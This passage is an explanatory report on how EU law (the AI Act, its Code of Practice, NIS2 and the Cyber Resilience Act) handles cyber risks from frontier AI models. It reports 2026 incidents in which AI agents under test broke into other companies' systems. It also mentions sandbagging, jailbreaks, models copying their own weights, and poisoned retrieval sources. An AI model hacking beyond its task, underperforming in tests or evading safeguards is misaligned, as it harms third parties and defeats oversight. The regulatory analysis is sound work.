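# EU cybersecurity and AI law, cyber risks from frontier models, and European technological sovereignty

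## Frontier models, cyberattacks and the EU laws that apply

Between 2022 and 2024, the European Union adopted several laws that regulate cybersecurity. Each applies to a different party, such as AI developers, software makers, operators of power grids and banks, or the governments that must respond when an attack spreads. In 2026, AI models became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The strongest of these are frontier models, the most capable AI models available or under development at a given time. American companies develop the leading ones. One of them, Anthropic, introduced Claude Mythos early in the year, and European authorities waited months for access to it.

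The EU therefore has to determine whether rules drafted with human attackers in mind still work when software does much of the attacking. It also has to decide what Europe needs in order to test such models, obtain them or build its own. European politicians discuss this practical problem as one of technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to use, control and, where needed, produce critical technology without another state or company being able to cut off access.

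### From a flaw to damage

Attackers often get into a network through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that they can use. For instance, a login page may fail to check what visitors type, which lets an attacker type a command. An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to produce an exploit, a working method of using it. This takes skill and patience, because software crashes, versions differ and protective measures get in the way.

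Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day while no fix exists and an N-day once it is public. Attackers can still use an N-day against organisations that have not installed the fix. The fix even helps them, because comparing the old and new versions of the program can reveal where the flaw was. Time-to-patch is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of the fix on affected systems. Much of European policy in this field aims to shorten it.

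An exploit gets the attacker into one machine, but rarely the one they want. They then look for passwords, map the network, gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. The damage comes last, when they copy data, encrypt it for ransom or switch something off. It can reach organisations whose networks the attacker did not need to break into. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) describes how ransomware at a single IT supplier in Sweden disrupted human resources reporting at about 200 local and regional authorities.

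Some attacks skip most of this sequence. In phishing, the attacker tricks an employee into handing over a password. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, without ever entering the network.

AI can help attackers at nearly every stage of a cyberattack. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people), adapting exploits and coordinating multi-stage attacks. Some of these uses are already common among criminals. ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, found that attackers use AI to write persuasive phishing messages, fake voices and video, build deceptive websites and develop malicious software, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog*.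 In such cases a person still runs the attack and uses the model for individual tasks.

The larger change in 2026 is in how vulnerabilities are discovered. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), an account of ENISA's latest assessment, reports that frontier AI is cutting discovery time from days to hours and describes Mythos as a substantial advance. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, cites an industry estimate that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability in their open source components.

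Defenders can run the same searches on their own systems without having to hide. But someone then has to check that each reported flaw is real, decide which of several hundred to fix first, inform the maker, write the fix and install it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine that the fix has not reached. The Commission concludes that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at fixing them, which gives attackers a structural advantage. Help Net Security notes that operators of some critical services may come under pressure to install fixes automatically because internal approval takes too long. But an automatic update can itself take down a system, and checking AI-written patches may become the next bottleneck.

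### What models do in tests, and what attackers do in Europe

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to the European Commission's summary of the institute's work, that length has been doubling over months rather than years, and recent results suggest that the pace may be increasing. If the length doubled every six months (an assumption made only for illustration), it would grow from one hour to eight hours in a year and a half.

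The institute's 2026 tests also include a simulated network attack in 32 steps. Unlike a single puzzle, it tests whether a model can get through a long sequence in which one failure can end the whole run. If a model succeeds at each step with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent and it cannot retry, it completes the chain with probability *p*³². That is about 3% when *p* is 90%, 19% when it is 95% and 52% when it is 98%. Real steps are not independent, and a model can usually try again, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show why the ability to finish an attack can appear rather suddenly, after models have improved only a little at each step.

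The simulated network has no active defenders, so a model is not penalised for attacking in ways that would be easy to detect. In a company with a staffed security centre, somebody may notice a strange login, cut the machine off and reset the passwords, and the attacker then has to start again or work more quietly. A completed run is therefore evidence that the model can do the technical work against an unmonitored network, but weak evidence that it could breach a well-defended organisation such as a large bank. How much this should reassure Europe depends on how many of its organisations resemble the bank. ENISA's survey is not encouraging, since 43% of the IT service management providers that answered had run no cybersecurity assessment over a full year.

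ENISA advises, coordinates and runs shared services, but does not supervise AI developers. Its yearly Threat Landscape, published in September 2026, covers 8,257 incidents from 2025. ENISA (2026) reported that DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of them and unauthorised access 39.5%. Ideology drove 57.3% of incidents. Many of these were by activists who flood government websites over the war in Ukraine or the conflict in the Middle East, and most of the ideological attacks did little harm. Financially motivated crime accounted for 29.3% and did the most short-term damage, especially through ransomware. State espionage accounted for 5.9%. Criminals and state-linked groups also used AI that year, although "often in a supporting role", according to ENISA as quoted in Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*.

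One could read these numbers as a reason for calm, and I think that would be a mistake.

ENISA collected the incidents mainly from open sources, which favours attacks that perpetrators boast about over intrusions that nobody has noticed. Every incident in the set also predates Mythos. The agency's figure for exploited vulnerabilities as a route to unauthorised access is 60.4%, so real intruders already rely on the step that frontier models speed up most.

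In November 2026 ENISA published its two-yearly assessment of cybersecurity in the Union. It kept the threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. That rating does not yet include the effect of AI, which the agency is still evaluating. Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack is approaching zero. According to the assessment, however, 45% of the IT service management providers in ENISA's survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and these firms run systems for other organisations.

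In October and November, attackers hit supermarket refrigeration systems in at least nine European countries, blood banks in France and elsewhere suffered similar attacks, and a vulnerability in PHP, a language behind many websites, led several EU governments to take pages offline. The published accounts do not support attributing all of this to AI. In a statement carried by Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*, ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, named frontier models and the refrigeration incidents as two developments that expose gaps in operations, but did not present one as the cause of the other.

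### Three different risks

Public debate tends to treat three risks as one, though they call for different remedies. The first is misuse, where a criminal or a state uses a model to carry out a cyberattack. The second is that a model acts outside its instructions, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The third is loss of access, where a hospital, a bank or a public authority cannot get a model that would help it find its own security flaws, or loses it because the developer or a foreign government withdraws it.

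A measure that reduces one of these risks can make another worse. Under structured access, a developer releases a model or its cyber functions only to organisations it has vetted. This keeps the tool from many criminals, but also from every European operator that is not on the list. The European Commission accepts that safety may justify such restrictions but complains that the criteria for choosing recipients are often not transparent. By contrast, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model without the developer's involvement, so nobody can withdraw it from defenders or attackers.

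Some cases fit more than one category. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe, and a tired engineer accepts it. The model does something its owner never wanted, but an attacker caused this. The remedy is largely up to the operator, who can limit what the assistant may do and check where its information comes from.

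### Which law binds whom

Four of the five main laws are regulations, which apply directly throughout the EU. The fifth, NIS2, is a directive, so each member state has to pass its own law to give it effect. The table draws on the Commission's Action Plan and an overview on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties in cybersecurity | Position in December 2026 |
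|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of AI models, among others | Assess and reduce systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including cyber misuse | Commission can enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Build products securely, handle vulnerabilities, report those under active exploitation | Reporting since 11 September 2026; full application from 11 December 2027 |
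| NIS2 Directive | Operators in 18 critical sectors | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; report incidents | Due in national law since October 2024; some states are late |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial institutions | Manage digital risks and withstand disruption | Applies since January 2025 |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Member states, with support from EU bodies | Test preparedness, share information, help one another in large incidents | In force since February 2025 |

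A flaw in a router shows how EU laws divide responsibility for cybersecurity. Suppose a frontier model can find vulnerabilities in routers. Under the AI Act, its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, must assess whether criminals could use it for that purpose and take measures against such use. If someone exploits a flaw in a router, the manufacturer must report and address it under the Cyber Resilience Act. A hospital that uses the router must manage the risk in its own network under NIS2, and a bank must do so under DORA. If the attack overwhelms several countries at once, their governments can call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of vetted private companies set up under the Cyber Solidarity Act for such emergencies. The attackers can be prosecuted under criminal law if the police can identify and reach them.

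The EU has only the powers its member states have conferred on it by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each state. Governments have kept this responsibility because it covers their intelligence services and secrets they share with few allies, and because voters hold them to account when protection fails. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its technology, so the Act may cover a tool when a bank uses it but not when an army does. This distinction is awkward for frontier models, because the same ability to find software flaws can be used for both repair and espionage.

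### Solid framework or inadequate rules?

On 6 May 2026 the European Parliament's internal market committee debated Mythos and the risks of similar models. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from the centre-right to the left warned that the EU's rules were not sufficient. These were individual members' views, not a resolution of the whole Parliament, and their reasons differed a good deal.

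José Cepeda, a Spanish social democrat, objected that the AI Act leaves out military systems. Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that the framework could deal with open source models of comparable strength, which developers in China or elsewhere might produce within six to twelve months, and she wanted Europe to have its own capabilities. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to defend itself, and pressed for the Cyber Resilience Act to apply sooner. The Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis thought most of the risk came from old software still in use and asked the Commission for guidelines on getting rid of it. His Austrian colleague Anna Stürgkh feared large attacks on hospitals and banks and demanded clear rules. Several members resented that Anthropic had declined to take part.

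The Commission's representatives answered that the framework was designed to last and now needed proper implementation and some clarification. Despina Spanou, a senior official in its digital department, argued that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would secure both models with systemic risk and products that contain AI. Lucilla Sioli heads the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. She said that from August it would be able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model on the European market. But Spanou conceded that talks on revising the Cybersecurity Act, which covers ENISA and security certification, might reveal gaps, and ENISA's director of operations, Hans de Vries, suggested writing the lessons of Mythos into laws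 under review.

Two months later, in the Action Plan, the Commission again described the existing laws as a solid framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". The plan is a communication, a document in which the Commission announces what it intends to do, and it creates no legal obligations for companies or member states. Its planned Blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities will be guidance and will not impose new obligations on providers either.

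Much therefore depends on how the laws are implemented, and the evidence on that is mixed. The laws do influence organisations. According to Giornale di Brescia, 70% of those in ENISA's assessment name compliance as the main driver of their cybersecurity spending. The number of member states with a national policy for disclosing vulnerabilities has also risen from 7 to 17 since 2024. But two years after the deadline, some states had still not put NIS2 into national law. Official scores also seem at odds with what organisations report. Member states score 89.91 out of 100 for the way important operators manage their supply chains, while 37% of organisations in the separate survey call this the hardest NIS2 requirement to meet, and more than a third of those outside banking feel predominantly unprepared.

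The weak point in the Commission's case is timing. The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full only about three years after its adoption. If the length of the tasks that models can carry out alone doubled every six months, an illustrative assumption, it would grow 64-fold in that time. Even a sound framework can therefore leave several years in which attackers have the new tools before all of the defenders' new duties apply. The fresh legislation that some MEPs want would also take years, so Schaldemose's demand for earlier application and Groothuis's demand for guidelines on old software fit the problem better.

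The Commission's claim is weakest on loss of access. The AI Act lets the AI Office obtain a model to evaluate its risks, but none of the five laws requires a provider to supply one to a European hospital or bank that wants to find flaws in its own systems. The Commission acknowledges in the same Action Plan that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that their availability often depends on opaque decisions made abroad.

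## What the AI Act requires of companies that develop frontier models

The AI Act is the only one of the five laws that EU legislators wrote with AI developers in mind. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, which *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office.

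### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the sums and multiplications a computer performs) to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

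The further duties begin when a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this once the developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train the model, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

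Engineers estimate training compute as roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Doubling both numbers raises the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the presumption applies.

Compute is a useful measure because a company knows it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to cyber risk. A developer could train a fairly small model to be very good at writing exploits, and the duties would then apply only if the Commission noticed the model and designated it.

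Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, which can happen during training. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. Providers that publish their model's parameters must still notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

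### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models to identify systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The text in RGPD's *Article 55* adds that evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

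Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to come from high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A model that finds exploitable flaws in routers across Europe would probably pose such a risk, while one that writes phishing emails no better than older models do probably would not.

Article 55 does not specify how capable a model may be before its provider must withhold it. For that, most providers turn to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the voluntary code of July 2025, drafted by independent experts, which they can use to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence covers models that make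 large, sophisticated attacks significantly easier or more damaging, for instance by automatically finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits.

### How a provider assesses cyber offence

Suppose a fictional company, Halvard, has signed the Code and plans to place a new model on the EU market on Monday, 1 March 2027. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU in the course of business.

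Halvard first needs a written framework for managing risk, which its management must have approved by 15 February at the latest, two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. In the framework, Halvard defines risk tiers for cyber offence. Samwald and colleagues require tiers that describe what a model can do, that someone can measure, and that include at least one level the model has not reached. Halvard might choose these:

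- Tier 1: the model helps a beginner use an exploit that is already public.
- Tier 2: it finds new flaws in well-maintained software and writes working exploits for them.
- Tier 3: it carries out a whole attack on a defended company network without human help.

The company must also state which protective measures each tier requires, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

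In the evaluation that follows, testers have to draw out the model's full ability with at least the skill and tools that real attackers would bring, because weaker testing would make the model look less dangerous than it is. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can because it is being tested. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where they need it. Halvard must also test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

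Halvard uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this estimate as a number or as a label such as "moderate". It then adds a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, Halvard must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

If the model has reached Tier 2, Halvard could filter the training data, monitor what users ask, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It could also stage access by offering the model only to vetted users at first. The Code expressly lists this kind of structured access among its examples of suitable measures (Samwald et al.), but does not require the vetted group to include any European organisation.

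Halvard must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. It can go without them if the new model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case it can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Qualified evaluators are scarce in Europe, so providers may well need the second exception.

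### The Model Report

Halvard puts all of this into a Model Report for the AI Office. It must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that officials can see what the model did. Halvard must also describe the limits of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

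The report is due by the time the model enters the market. But if the AI Office considers Halvard to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. In this example, the full report would be due by 22 March, three weeks after customers began using the model.

Providers have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. If Halvard deliberately gives the model new abilities that could undermine the original justification for the model, it must finish the new assessment before that version reaches the market.

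Samwald and colleagues allow a provider to redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws that bind the provider require it. For an American company, these include American laws. The US government could therefore lawfully keep European regulators from reading about the cyber capabilities that concern them most, since secrecy is most likely where a capability has military value.

### Reporting incidents

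If a model contributes to a serious incident, the Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

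The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If an attack does lasting damage to a power grid on 1 June and Halvard learns on 10 June that the attackers used its model, its report is due by 12 June. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

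A provider can report an incident only if it learns of it. It can see what people ask its model, but usually not what they do with the answers. A request to examine router software looks much the same from a security engineer as from a criminal. The Code expects providers to follow police and media reports and to offer outsiders a way to report incidents. But the law firm Latham & Watkins observed that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway in deciding what counts.

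### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the provider's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. Limits on access would then achieve little, so the Code also sets cybersecurity requirements for providers.

Each signatory must name the adversaries its defences should withstand. These must include outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also include insiders, which in the Code covers the model itself if it tries to copy its parameters elsewhere. Required measures include encrypting the parameters, recording where every copy is, limiting who can access them and isolating the model from other systems.

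An intelligence service can spend far more than €1 million. Samwald and colleagues do not name states among the adversaries, but they require providers to consider "other expected threat actors" in view of what their models can do. If a model can find new vulnerabilities, it is hard to see how its provider could reasonably leave states out, although the provider makes that decision initially.

The theft rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already available for download. This exemption makes sense because an attacker would gain little by stealing such a model.

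### Who signed, and what refusal changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the Commission's list.

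A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, the company has to work out its own method and persuade officials that it is good enough. Signatories have less paperwork and a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects.

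CSET writes that signatories of the Code have a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker, and Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act attaches the formal presumption to harmonised standards, so regulators can still investigate and fine a signatory.

The difference between signing the Code and refusing may also be smaller than it looks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Meta could therefore refuse on principle and still have to do much the same work, with less certainty about the result.

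### What the Commission can do

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the enforcement powers that its head, Lucilla Sioli, had outlined to MEPs in May. Officials usually begin by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it. The European Commission adds in the Action Plan that it can also require measures to reduce a risk and, ultimately, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

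The first requests went out in late August (Mondaq dates them to the 29th, Mätzler to the 24th). They covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

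The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's page *Article 101*, which gives the article's text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure.

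Suppose that Halvard refuses to let the AI Office examine its model in 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher. Halvard's turnover in 2026 was €4 billion, so it could owe up to €120 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory owe 30% of them.

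The actual fine may be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. It must also present its preliminary findings and give Halvard a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Because the maximum fine is based on the preceding year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current turnover for a fast-growing company. If Halvard's sales triple to €12 billion in 2027, the maximum is still €120 million, or 1% of current turnover. If a fifth of those sales come from the EU, the company earns that amount there in about 18 days, so an order to withdraw its models from the European market would soon cost it more than the largest possible fine. Market restriction is therefore the more serious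 threat, but it would also hurt Europe, because European users would lose access to the models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, does not appear to have changed these rules. According to Help Net Security, the package postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Neither change concerns the safety duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's text of Article 101 shows no amendment, and enforcement began on the date originally planned.

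### How much the Act leaves to providers

Older models have longer to comply. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones. A model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 therefore has until August 2027. The extra time matters less for cyberattacks, because the models that caused alarm in 2026 are all newer.

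Under the Code, a provider may still use a model from before July 2025 as a safe reference, even if it never went through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider can then skip external evaluation of a new model that scores no higher than the reference and raises no new concerns. This mostly saves providers needless work on weak models, and a model with a clear advance in cyber capability should not qualify.

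A more serious objection is that each provider writes its own risk tiers. Halvard might require restricted access once its model can discover new exploits, while a competitor waits until its model can complete an entire attack. With equally capable models, only Halvard would restrict its release, yet both companies could cite a documented procedure. The competitor would also have a commercial advantage. Providers must justify their tiers, and the AI Office can challenge them, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a common level of cyber capability at which every company must act.

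The Commission explains this flexibility only briefly. In the Action Plan, it maintains that the requirements "continue to be proportionate to the capabilities of the technology at hand". It also values the Code for reducing paperwork and giving companies legal certainty. Samwald and colleagues, the experts who drafted the Code, give fuller reasons. They argue that methods for assessing and reducing these risks are still developing, that the rules must keep up with rapid change, and that a company which finds a better or more efficient method should be free to use it.

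This is a good argument about methods, because a test that legislators had written into the Act in 2024 would probably be too easy for the models of 2026. It is less convincing about the level of risk that a company may accept, because the people who bear that risk are mostly neither its customers nor its shareholders. Patients in a hospital under attack, for example, have no say in how much risk Halvard accepts. The AI Office could publish a minimum tier for cyber offence and revise it every year. Companies would still be free to choose their tests, but they could not compete over how much danger to tolerate.

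The Act also does not require regulators to approve a model before release, as European regulators do for medicines. An approval system would require the AI Office to have enough specialists to examine each model quickly, and a long queue would delay defenders' access to new tools as well as attackers'. Checking models after release is also more workable than it is for most products, because a provider that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off within hours, although it cannot do this with an open-weight model.

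Even if a model stays on the provider's servers, an attacker could act before the AI Office does. Halvard's full report may reach the Office three weeks after release, and officials must then read it, ask questions and perhaps run their own tests. In that time, an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use the model to find vulnerabilities and then exploit them. Withdrawing the model later would stop further searches, but the attacker would keep the exploits already developed.

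## Whether the AI Act covers testing, internal use and restricted release

Most of Halvard's deadlines run from the day its model enters the EU market. But a developer can work with a model for months before that day, and may never sell it at all. Suppose that Halvard does one of three things with a new model:

- It offers the model to 40 companies it has vetted and to nobody else.
- It keeps the model in-house, where its engineers use it to write and check software.
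- It tests how well the model can hack, and during the test the model gets into the computers of an unrelated company.

The AI Act covers restricted release fairly clearly, as long as somebody in the EU receives the model. It is less clear whether the Act covers internal use. Some provisions imply that it covers testing, and others imply that it doesn't. The dispute over testing has become urgent because several developers lost control of models they were testing in 2026.

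### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during its tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google made a similar admission on 18 September about a Gemini model and three companies.

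Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a longer list on 9 October. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports that she also named Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, and that European websites were among the targets.

European regulators learned of the main incidents from the companies. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software for the programming language Ruby. Soares says the AI Act required OpenAI to report it. If Soares is right, the Act already applied to a model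 in testing.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Code of Practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's own definition does not list them. If a model breaks into a company's systems and only reads its files, a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it has nothing to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

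### Restricted release

Article 3's definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers and covers commercial supply even if it is free. If one of Halvard's 40 companies is a bank in Frankfurt that tries the model for free, Halvard has placed the model on the market and must give the AI Office a Model Report. Lending the model to a public laboratory for a safety test probably doesn't count as placing it on the market, since the loan is hardly a commercial supply.

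Vetting customers is therefore a way to meet the safety duties, but it does not remove them. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected partners as the kind of measure the Code suggests for reducing systemic risk.

The Act may not cover a model released only outside the EU. If all 40 companies are American and use the model only in the United States, Halvard has a good argument that it has not placed the model on the EU market. It would then not have to report to the AI Office on that model, even though criminals who obtained it could attack Europe as easily as anywhere else. This is perverse, because a developer that leaves Europeans off its list denies them the tool and may also escape EU oversight.

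The gap may be narrower in practice. Large American companies have European subsidiaries, and if staff in Dublin or Munich use the model under the parent company's contract, Halvard has probably supplied it for use in the EU. Whether the Act covered Mythos in its first months therefore depends on both who the recipients were and where they used it.

### Internal use

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, is most concerned about companies that let such models independently carry out AI research. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one, and outsiders rarely know it exists.

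The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is the finished tool built around a model, such as a coding assistant. It covers companies that place models on the EU market. It also covers companies that place systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, including for their own use. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

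The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Halvard could rely on it if employees in Dublin used the model to summarise their meetings. If they used it to write the security code for Halvard's public chatbot, the exception would probably not apply, because customers depend on that code. The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the exception may not be available to Halvard in either case.

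This argument for coverage is reasonably good when a company uses the model in a European office, but much weaker when all the users are in California. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but under settled case law a recital cannot override an article or add a duty that the articles do not contain. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to bring internal deployment within Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, and tests them against objections based on the same article, including the exclusion for scientific research. Andrš concludes, with suitable caution, that companies cannot assume the Act excludes AI they keep in-house.

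Even if the Act applies, somebody has to tell the AI Office about the model. Companies have a duty to notify the Commission, but this relies on the company accepting that it is covered. The AI Office has also set up a channel for employees to report violations confidentially, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). For internal models, employee reports may prove more useful than company notifications.

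### Testing: the case against coverage

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places the model on the market or puts the system into service. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and let developers experiment without regulatory supervision.

Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, may be an even greater obstacle for the Commission. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 55 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. If an unreleased model does not meet the legal definition of a general-purpose model, its provider has no Article 55 duties for that model, however dangerous it is.

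These are the strongest arguments in the dispute because both provisions are binding articles, their wording is plain, and they support each other. But the exclusion ends when the provider releases the model, and further testing does not restore it for a model that customers already use. A court would therefore have to consider each model in an incident separately. Recital 97 also describes the exception more narrowly, as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that a company both tests and uses to write production software would fall outside that wording.

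### Testing: the case for coverage

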